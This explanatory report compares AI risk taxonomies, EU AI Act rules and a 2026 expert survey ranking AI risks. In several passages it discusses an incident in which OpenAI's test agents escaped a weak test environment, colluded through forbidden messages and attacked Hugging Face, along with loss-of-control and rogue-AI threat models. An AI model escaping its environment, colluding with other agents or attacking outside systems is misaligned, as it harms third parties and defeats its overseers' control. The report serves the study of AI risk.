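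- Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which means use by customers and not just by developers.

Each variable also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. The documents placed 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by hazard or harm. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger, the Google researcher who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and her co-authors. Many risks in the database did not fit it, especially safety failures, security flaws and weak governance, so they added places for these. The result has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

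1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

One researcher coded each risk based on the source's wording, consulting the team where necessary. The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks in the Domain Taxonomy. The rest lacked the necessary detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. Many risks belong in several subdomains, but the team placed each only in the one that fitted best. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

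A document's entry can therefore omit some of the risks the document describes. In Critch and Russell's paper, the story about the arrest-predicting program ends in a cycle of "deeply unfair socioeconomic discrimination", but Slattery and colleagues list the paper under weapons and mass harm, competition, governance failure and lack of robustness, and not under discrimination. They probably coded the paper's six types of risk and not the stories that illustrate them.

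### Sorting by accountability or by source

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who draw a "fault tree" to make sure that they have covered every way a system could fail. They start from the condition that AI has helped to cause harm on the scale of a whole society, and then ask up to five questions:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
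2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

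Every answer leads to another question or to a type, so no societal-scale harm can fall outside the tree. Critch and Russell admit that this alone does not make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They chose accountability because it helps show where new risks may come from and which policies could work. Their real-life example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, which punishing one company would not have prevented because it arose from interactions between many companies' trading programs. The crash took more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes.

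Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's 2023 overview covers only catastrophic risks and divides them among four sources: malicious use, a competitive AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks are accidents caused by poor safety practices at a laboratory or another user of AI. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against their makers' wishes. The division helps in choosing a remedy, since a better safety culture might prevent a laboratory accident but would not stop a terrorist.

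The *International AI Safety Report* has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division into misuse, accidents and structure. The categories stayed the same between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but their contents changed. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues treated bias as a malfunction and market concentration as a systemic risk. They were concerned that if many banks or hospitals relied on a few models, one flaw could affect them all at once. When they narrowed their scope in 2026, neither subject kept its own section. Malfunctions now cover unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy. A company that used only the newer edition as a checklist could miss bias and the concentration of wealth and power.

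### Where each worry falls

The table shows where each risk falls in the four schemes. Critch and Russell do not use these risks as headings, so their column comes from applying their questions to each risk.

| Worry | MIT subdomains | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human values | No close match; parts of 5.1 (overreliance), 5.2 (loss of human agency) and 6.3 (devaluation of human effort) | Types 1 to 4, depending on who is accountable and what they expected | No category; partly AI race and malicious use | 2025: no section; 2026: systemic risks (human autonomy) |
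| Concentration of wealth and power | 6.1 (power centralization) and 6.2 (inequality and worse jobs) | No type of its own; Type 1 if it results from competition, Type 4 or 6 if someone pursues it | Malicious use | 2025: systemic risks; 2026: no section |
| Loss of control | 5.2 (loss of human agency), 7.1 (AI pursuing its own goals) and 7.4 (lack of transparency) | Type 1 if gradual; usually Types 2 to 4 if one developer's system escapes | Rogue AIs; AI race if gradual | Malfunctions; partly human autonomy in 2026 |
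| Bias | 1.1 (unfair discrimination) and 1.3 (unequal performance across groups) | Type 1, 3 or 4 | None | 2025: malfunctions; 2026: no section |

Loss of control falls under three MIT subdomains because people can lose control in different ways. Suppose a hospital uses AI to allocate beds. If the staff stop checking its decisions, the problem belongs under 5.2. If the AI meets its targets by sending patients home too early, against the hospital's wishes, it belongs under 7.1. If nobody can find out why it sends a particular patient home, it belongs under 7.4. The hospital could fix the first problem by giving staff the time and authority to overrule the AI, but the second needs better targets and the third needs a system people can interpret.

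The split also affects any count of how much attention loss of control gets. Of the documents in the repository, 49% cover AI pursuing its own goals, 34% cover loss of human agency and 30% cover lack of transparency. These figures cannot be added, because one document may cover more than one of these topics. Lack of transparency is a different kind of problem from the other two, because it makes control harder but can also stop an auditor from finding bias.

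Value erosion fits worst, and its different meanings fall under different subdomains. A chatbot telling a man he was right to deceive his wife could belong under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, which includes failures in moral reasoning. Handing moral decisions to a chatbot belongs under 5.2. The nearest subdomain for a population's values becoming more alike is 6.3, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes it in terms of art, music and other cultural experiences, not moral views. Value lock-in has no subdomain of its own. The closest match is 6.1, where Slattery and colleagues warn that a regime with AI built into its means of social control could be extremely difficult to dismantle.

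The taxonomies have no clear place for someone who adopts a chatbot's morals but still feels free and makes their own decisions. The relevant subdomains cover dependence and lost autonomy, and this person may have neither problem. The change could still be harmful, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary moral change, which may be one reason it has no category of its own.

Critch and Russell's tree classifies cases of value erosion by what the developers expected. In one story, a company releases a free chatbot that advises people on stress. More than half of all people in their twenties come to use it, and groups of friends who all received the same advice leave college or their jobs together. This is Type 2, because the developers did not expect so many users and had never tested the chatbot on groups of friends. In another story, a company with over a billion users offers software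 that drafts emails and explains its suggestions. The software gets more approval when it makes users nervous about offending people, so it learns to make them nervous, and many become distrustful. This is Type 3, because the company expected a large impact but thought it would be good. The distinction is more useful to a developer than to a psychologist, who might see the two harms as similar. The developer would need wider testing in the first case and a better measure of success in the second.

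### Classifying a hiring screener

Suppose hiring software rejects older applicants more often because it treats gaps in employment as a warning sign, which its vendor did not intend. MIT's Causal Taxonomy classifies this risk according to how a source describes it. If the source attributes the problem to the software's decisions, the cause is AI, the outcome is unintentional and the timing is after deployment. This is the second most common combination in the repository, with 14% of the risks. If the source attributes the problem to the vendor's choice of training data, the cause is human and the timing is before deployment, a combination with only 3% of the risks.

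In the Domain Taxonomy, the screener belongs under 1.1, which Slattery and colleagues illustrate with discriminatory hiring. It would belong under 1.3 if the main problem were accuracy, for example if its training data included too few applications from nurses trained in Ghana for it to judge them well.

Critch and Russell's tree covers only harms that reach a whole society, so it excludes harm from applicant-screening software at one small firm. If hundreds of employers use similar software from many vendors, no group is primarily accountable and the harm is Type 1, which is where Critch and Russell place their own story about employers who screen applicants. If one vendor supplies all the employers, it is accountable and presumably expects a major impact. The harm is then Type 3 if the vendor saw no substantial risk, and Type 4 if it knew about the risk and carried on for profit. An audit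 could therefore move the harm from Type 3 to Type 4 even if the software stays the same, because a vendor that reads the results and does nothing can no longer say it did not expect the harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme does not cover the screener, because unfair rejections are not a catastrophe in their sense. The screener would count as a malfunction under Bengio and colleagues' 2025 scheme, but their 2026 scheme has no category for it.

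### Classifying the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents is harder to classify. In MIT's Causal Taxonomy, the cause is AI, and the outcome counts as intentional even though OpenAI did not intend it, because the break-in was an expected result of what the agents were trying to do. The timing is mostly before deployment, since OpenAI was testing the agents and most of them ran on a model it never meant to release.

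Fewer than 2% of the risks in the repository combine these three features. The 74 documents, all written before the attack, more often describe AI acting deliberately after its release (5%). Slattery and colleagues had warned in March 2026 that too much focus on deployed systems could "blind us to threats from development itself". But a security engineer might well blame the attack on OpenAI's weak test environment, and so classify the cause as human and the outcome as unintentional.

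The case fits several subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy. The best fit is probably 7.1, which covers AI that acts against its designers' goals, including through reward hacking. Under 7.6, multi-agent risks, Slattery and colleagues describe collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways nobody wanted and get around safeguards. That also fits these agents, which exchanged tens of thousands of forbidden messages. Their offensive cyber skills come under 7.2, dangerous capabilities. The subdomain for cyberattacks covers people who use AI to attack others, but nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. If a coder recorded only 7.1, a later search for multi-agent risks would miss the case.

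The attack did not harm a whole society, so it does not meet the starting condition of Critch and Russell's tree. If the agents had disabled thousands of companies, however, the tree would apply, and OpenAI would be primarily accountable. OpenAI did not expect a test to affect the outside world, which suggests Type 2, whose examples include a "lab leak". But OpenAI has said publicly that it expects its most capable models to have a major impact and pose a substantial risk. If the classification uses that broader expectation, the result is Type 4, wilful indifference, because OpenAI did not intend harm.

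The tree places any developer that foresees a substantial risk but intends no harm in Type 4, however carefully the developer tries to prevent that harm. A company that never thought about the risk would fall into Type 3, which sounds less blameworthy. Adding a question about whether the creators took reasonable precautions would make the tree fairer.

Under the taxonomy of Hendrycks and colleagues, the attack has at least two sources. The agents' behaviour resembles that of a rogue AI, while the missed warnings and missing monitors are organisational risks. Under the taxonomy of Bengio and colleagues, the attack is a malfunction.

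Most of these disagreements come from differences in what the schemes cover and classify, not from disputes about what happened. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the screener out because they study only catastrophes, while the MIT team places it easily because it counts risks of any size. A court deciding whom to hold responsible needs Critch and Russell's questions about what the creators expected, but an engineer trying to prevent the next escape learns more from distinguishing misaligned agents from poor monitoring. A real event usually has several causes, so putting it in only one category loses information that someone will need.

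### Risks missing from the public list

The four worries leave out many of the risks that researchers discuss most. The table gives the share of documents in the MIT repository that mention some of them.

| Risk outside the four worries | MIT subdomain | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 4.2 (4.3 on the website) | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 2.1 | 56% |
| Unreliable systems | 7.3 | 56% |
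| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 4.1 | 51% |
| Environmental harm | 6.6 | 38% |
| False or misleading information | 3.1 | 37% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 4.3 (4.2 on the website) | 37% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 1.2 | 33% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7.6 | 7% |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 7.5 | 3% |

Only five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents. Four are in the first four rows of the table, and the fifth is unfair discrimination, at 63%. Power centralization appears in 41%. Bias, which people rarely mention to pollsters without prompting, is thus the risk that appears most often in these documents.

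The four risks partly cover some of the harms they seem to omit. Governments can use mass surveillance to concentrate power, and false information can distort the beliefs on which people base their moral judgments. Environmental harm and terrorism are clearer omissions. The electricity and water that data centres use would be a problem even if AI were fair, obedient and widely owned, and so would a terrorist using AI to design a weapon.

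The percentages measure how often authors mention a risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, which other researchers have asked experts to rate. They also left out documents about a single kind of risk or a single industry, and documents in languages other than English. Much specialist work on bias in courts and hiring is therefore missing, so the 63% figure is a poor measure of how much research exists on bias.

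### What classification changes in European law

In law, a risk's category can determine who has to act and by when. Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter has to assess:

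- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Of the four risks, only loss of control appears on the Code's list. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the loss of human values, but the Code's category covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers. A chatbot that flatters its users because they like it would probably not qualify. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination by a general-purpose model could still count as one.

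Discrimination in hiring mainly comes under separate rules. The Act classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk because of what employers use it for, however simple the model is. Its provider has to check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

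| | Systemic risks | High-risk uses such as hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a product under the rules | The capabilities of a general-purpose model | The purpose for which people use the software |
| Who has the main duties | The model's developer | The software's provider, with some duties for the employer |
| When the duties apply | Since 2 August 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |
| When the Commission can enforce them | Since 2 August 2026 | National authorities, not the Commission, do most of the enforcement |

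For high-risk AI in products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Discriminatory hiring remains illegal during the delay under the EU's older equal-treatment laws, but an applicant who suspects that a screening tool is biased will have to wait longer for the records and checks that could help prove it.

The Hugging Face attack involved two of the Code's four specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. It is still unclear how far the Act would cover such a case, because the Act exempts research and testing on models before their release, and only a few of the agents ran on a public model. A harm can therefore fit one of the Code's categories and still fall outside the law because of when it happened. Concentration of power is in neither column of the table. In the EU it falls mostly under competition law, which can restrain a dominant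 company but was not designed to stop a government from misusing AI.

### What governance documents cover

Power also gets little attention in AI governance documents. In *The MIT AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, compares more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts with the repository's 24 subdomains. The texts come from AGORA, an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model rated how well each text covered each risk.

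According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, power centralization was among the five subdomains that the fewest documents covered in the version of 23 March 2026. The others were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, environmental harm, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The most widely covered were security flaws, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency.

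The ratings are rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that an earlier pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, and that a full validation is still under way. An older page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for that result to be reliable. The team also found that the model tended to count risks as covered when a document merely contained governance-related language. That error would inflate the coverage ratings, so it cannot easily explain the low result for power centralization.

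The choice of documents is a more serious limitation. Most are American, and many are proposals that never became law. AGORA also collects only texts that deal directly with AI, so it would omit competition, tax and election laws that can limit concentrated power without mentioning AI. The finding therefore applies to AI-specific rules and does not show that the law as a whole lacks rules on concentrated power.

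A smaller comparison, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, had similar results. It scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 if a document did not address the risk to 3 if it contained both measures and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and the documents barely addressed economic and societal risks. Companies' voluntary policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced AI. The scores are one person's, but the method was different from MIT's.

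Researchers and lawmakers thus seem to have different priorities. Power centralization appears in 41% of the documents in the risk repository, more than lack of transparency (30%), yet lawmakers cover transparency far more often. The MIT team suggests that coverage may depend partly on how closely a risk matches established legal concepts. Legislators can adapt existing rules on privacy or computer security to AI, but they have fewer precedents for rules to stop an army or a tax office from becoming loyal to one person as it automates.

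## How 272 experts ranked AI risks

To estimate how likely and how harmful AI risks are, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks in MIT's Domain Taxonomy, which some of the same researchers had helped to build. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. There were three rounds:

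1. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings.
2. In October they saw how the others had rated each risk and why, without names, and could change their own answers.
3. In November they did this again with the October results.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can show an expert that they have misunderstood a definition. One panellist first rated schools and universities minimally vulnerable to the risks from many AI agents interacting, but changed the rating to highly vulnerable after reading the others' comments. The panellist may have learned from the comments or gone along with the group, and the method provides no way to tell which. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

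### The scale and the two scenarios

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues described each level in ten areas, and this table shows four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most |
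| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
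| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately left these efforts vague, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary audits and another a new regulator.

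MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the answers become a single severity score. Each level's number is multiplied by its probability, and the results are added:

expected severity = 1×p₁ + 2×p₂ + 3×p₃ + 4×p₄ + 5×p₅

One panellist gave unfair discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, so the expected severity is 3×0.7 + 4×0.3 = 3.3. Someone else could reach the same 3.3 with 10% for negligible harm, 20% for minor, 20% for substantial, 30% for severe and 20% for catastrophic. Both opinions get the same score, although only the second includes any chance of catastrophe. The scale also makes the step from severe to catastrophic no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. Readers therefore need to see the probability of catastrophe alongside the score.

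### What the panel expected

The table gives the panel's averages for the five risks with the highest severity scores and for the others closest to the four worries.

| Risk | Severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
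| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3.44 or less | Over 10% | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination, unequal performance, loss of human agency, and lack of transparency (each) | 3.44 or less | Over 5% | 5–10% |

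The ranges follow from three of the study's findings: no other risk scored higher than the top five, every risk had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe in both scenarios, and only five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations.

Of the four worries, only concentrated power made the top five. The interval around its average overlaps heavily with those of the risks ranked near it, so their exact order is unreliable. The interval shows how much the average would vary with a different selection of similar experts, but it doesn't account for mistakes that most of them share.

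The experts gave AI pursuing its own goals a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but no higher a severity score. This would make sense if many of them thought misalignment would do either little harm or a great deal. One panellist expected many narrow systems to cause smaller failures, and said that a single superintelligence would be closer to all or nothing.

Mitigations lowered every severity score by 0.36 to 0.53 points. They cut the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals by about half, and from power centralization by about two-fifths. One panellist said the risk from concentrated power persisted because pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition" and antitrust cases move slowly. The chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10%. Another panellist put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency at 10%, falling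 to 5% with mitigations, reasoning that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment or value lock-in.

### What counts as a catastrophe

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states in its summary that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. This finding drew the most attention, but the paper itself describes its figures more carefully, as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

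Adding up the 18 probabilities does not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had a 10% chance and the risks were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If a single event would trigger all of them, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about this combined chance.

A larger problem is that the top level combines very different events. A million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and a worldwide collapse of democracy all count equally, and Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. A panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in pay. That would count as a catastrophe on this scale even if society as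 a whole were flourishing.

Several panellists treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic because they add up to $100 billion over five years. One of them wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed that threshold. For someone who reads the scale this way, estimating the "chance of catastrophe" mostly means judging whether an existing kind of crime will continue. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion during a pilot test, because some current damage already exceeded the lower figure. This left a gap in the scale, and one expert asked where to put a loss between the two amounts.

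Another difficulty with bias is deciding what to compare the harm with. A panellist gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, making them less likely to receive transplants. Some die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, it isn't clear how many of those deaths the formula causes. The scale doesn't specify whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part, or only the harm that would not have happened without it.

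The answers on concentrated power also dealt with quite different harms. One panellist explained a rating by pointing to the losses investors would suffer if big companies squeezed out AI start-ups. Those losses might come to billions of dollars, but they are a very different kind of harm from a coup.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, and MIT Sloan, the university's business school, called the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The sources for these thresholds include American guidelines on dam safety. A dam failure is a definite event, and engineers can study past failures. Some of the catastrophes the panel rated are the total of many small losses, so applying the same threshold to them is misleading. The case for stronger precautions is better where the experts were thinking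 of deaths or a loss of democracy, but the averages do not show how often they were.

### Who was on the panel

The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of these completed the survey. Other respondents volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. People who worry about AI may be more willing to take such a survey, which would raise the estimates. Among those who gave the information, 79% were based in North America or Europe, and nine worked at frontier AI companies.

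Panellists rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise was 163 for lack of transparency, 100 for unfair discrimination, 80 for power centralization and 34 for environmental harm. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that different groups rated different risks. If specialists in power centralization are more pessimistic in general than specialists in discrimination, that alone will make power centralization look more severe.

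Experts in a risk are not necessarily skilled forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that they often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe more strictly. One required 800 million deaths. The researchers found their panel's figures consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but an error of that size could turn 10% into 1%.

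The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. Power centralization, by definition, includes greater inequality, which also has its own category. One panellist gave lack of transparency a low rating, reasoning that it does no harm by itself and that its consequences appear under other risks. Lack of transparency could contribute to several of the risks ranked above it, so its low rank doesn't mean that transparency is unimportant.

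### The risks that concerned experts most

In a separate question, each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as most concerning over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). The difference between first and second place was fewer than ten experts. If all the experts had chosen three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Power centralization was chosen nearly twice as often as that, though about three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

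This order differs from the severity ranking partly because everyone could choose any risk, including those outside their own field. People also chose for different reasons. One chose risks that would be hard to reverse and left out those that seemed likely to be controlled soon. Another chose loss of human agency because they expected others to neglect it. A third worried about risks combining, with a few companies gathering huge amounts of data and selling it to a government for surveillance.

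The biggest shift was in overreliance on AI, which ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. Growing dependence is hard to measure in deaths and dollars, so the severity scale may not have captured something the experts cared about. Competitive dynamics fell from the top three by severity to outside the top five concerns. Experts may have preferred to name the harms that a race could lead to.

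As in Pew's survey, the order also depends on whether similar worries share a category. Disinformation and loss of a shared reality are closely related, and up to 43.7% of the panel may have chosen at least one of them. Combined into one category, they could have ranked first.

### Those at risk and those responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. For nearly every risk, they typically rated AI users and the affected public 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability, but moderate at most for responsibility. Their typical rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 for responsibility and, for most risks, 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility.

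Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, ability to address the risk and influence over whether it happens. A rejected job applicant has hardly any ability or influence, so was bound to score low on responsibility. Such gaps are also normal. Airline passengers, for example, are more exposed to a crash than the engineers responsible for preventing it. The researchers' stronger point is that aviation has mandatory standards, inspections and liability to make the engineers' employers take care, but AI has few equivalents to counter the pressure to race.

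Some panellists objected to putting so much responsibility on developers. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, which a manufacturer can make harmless only by making it useless. Another argued that call centres, not chatbot makers, should look after the workers chatbots replace. On bias, one panellist said that cloud computing companies also matter, because many developers simply switch on their provider's bias checker and trust it. These disagreements are mainly about what people owe one another, so more evidence would not settle them.

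### Experts and the public

The public and the experts seem to have very different priorities. People who answered Pew's open question wrote most often about lost abilities and connections, and seldom about inequality. Nearly a quarter of the experts chose power centralization, while overreliance ranked only eighth among their concerns.

Much of this contrast could come from the questions, since the experts chose from a list of defined risks. The list also splits the public's main worry into two risks, overreliance and loss of human agency, which lowers the rank of each. When ABC's pollsters gave the public a list, over half saw a high risk of rising inequality, and even more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. That is closer to the ranking by the experts, who put weapons and cyberattacks first. But the ABC poll came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, while the experts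 had answered the year before.

Both groups are concerned about false information, which was the second most common answer to Pew's question and ranked fifth by severity among the experts. Neither group puts bias near the top. The experts may not have ranked it higher partly because, on their scale, even apartheid-like conditions fall short of a catastrophe.

Researchers would have to ask the two groups the same questions to find out how far they differ. They could first ask everyone to describe their main worry, then show them the 24 risks and ask them to choose three. If experts also wrote about dependence when they had no list, the gap over concentrated power would be partly a result of the survey format.
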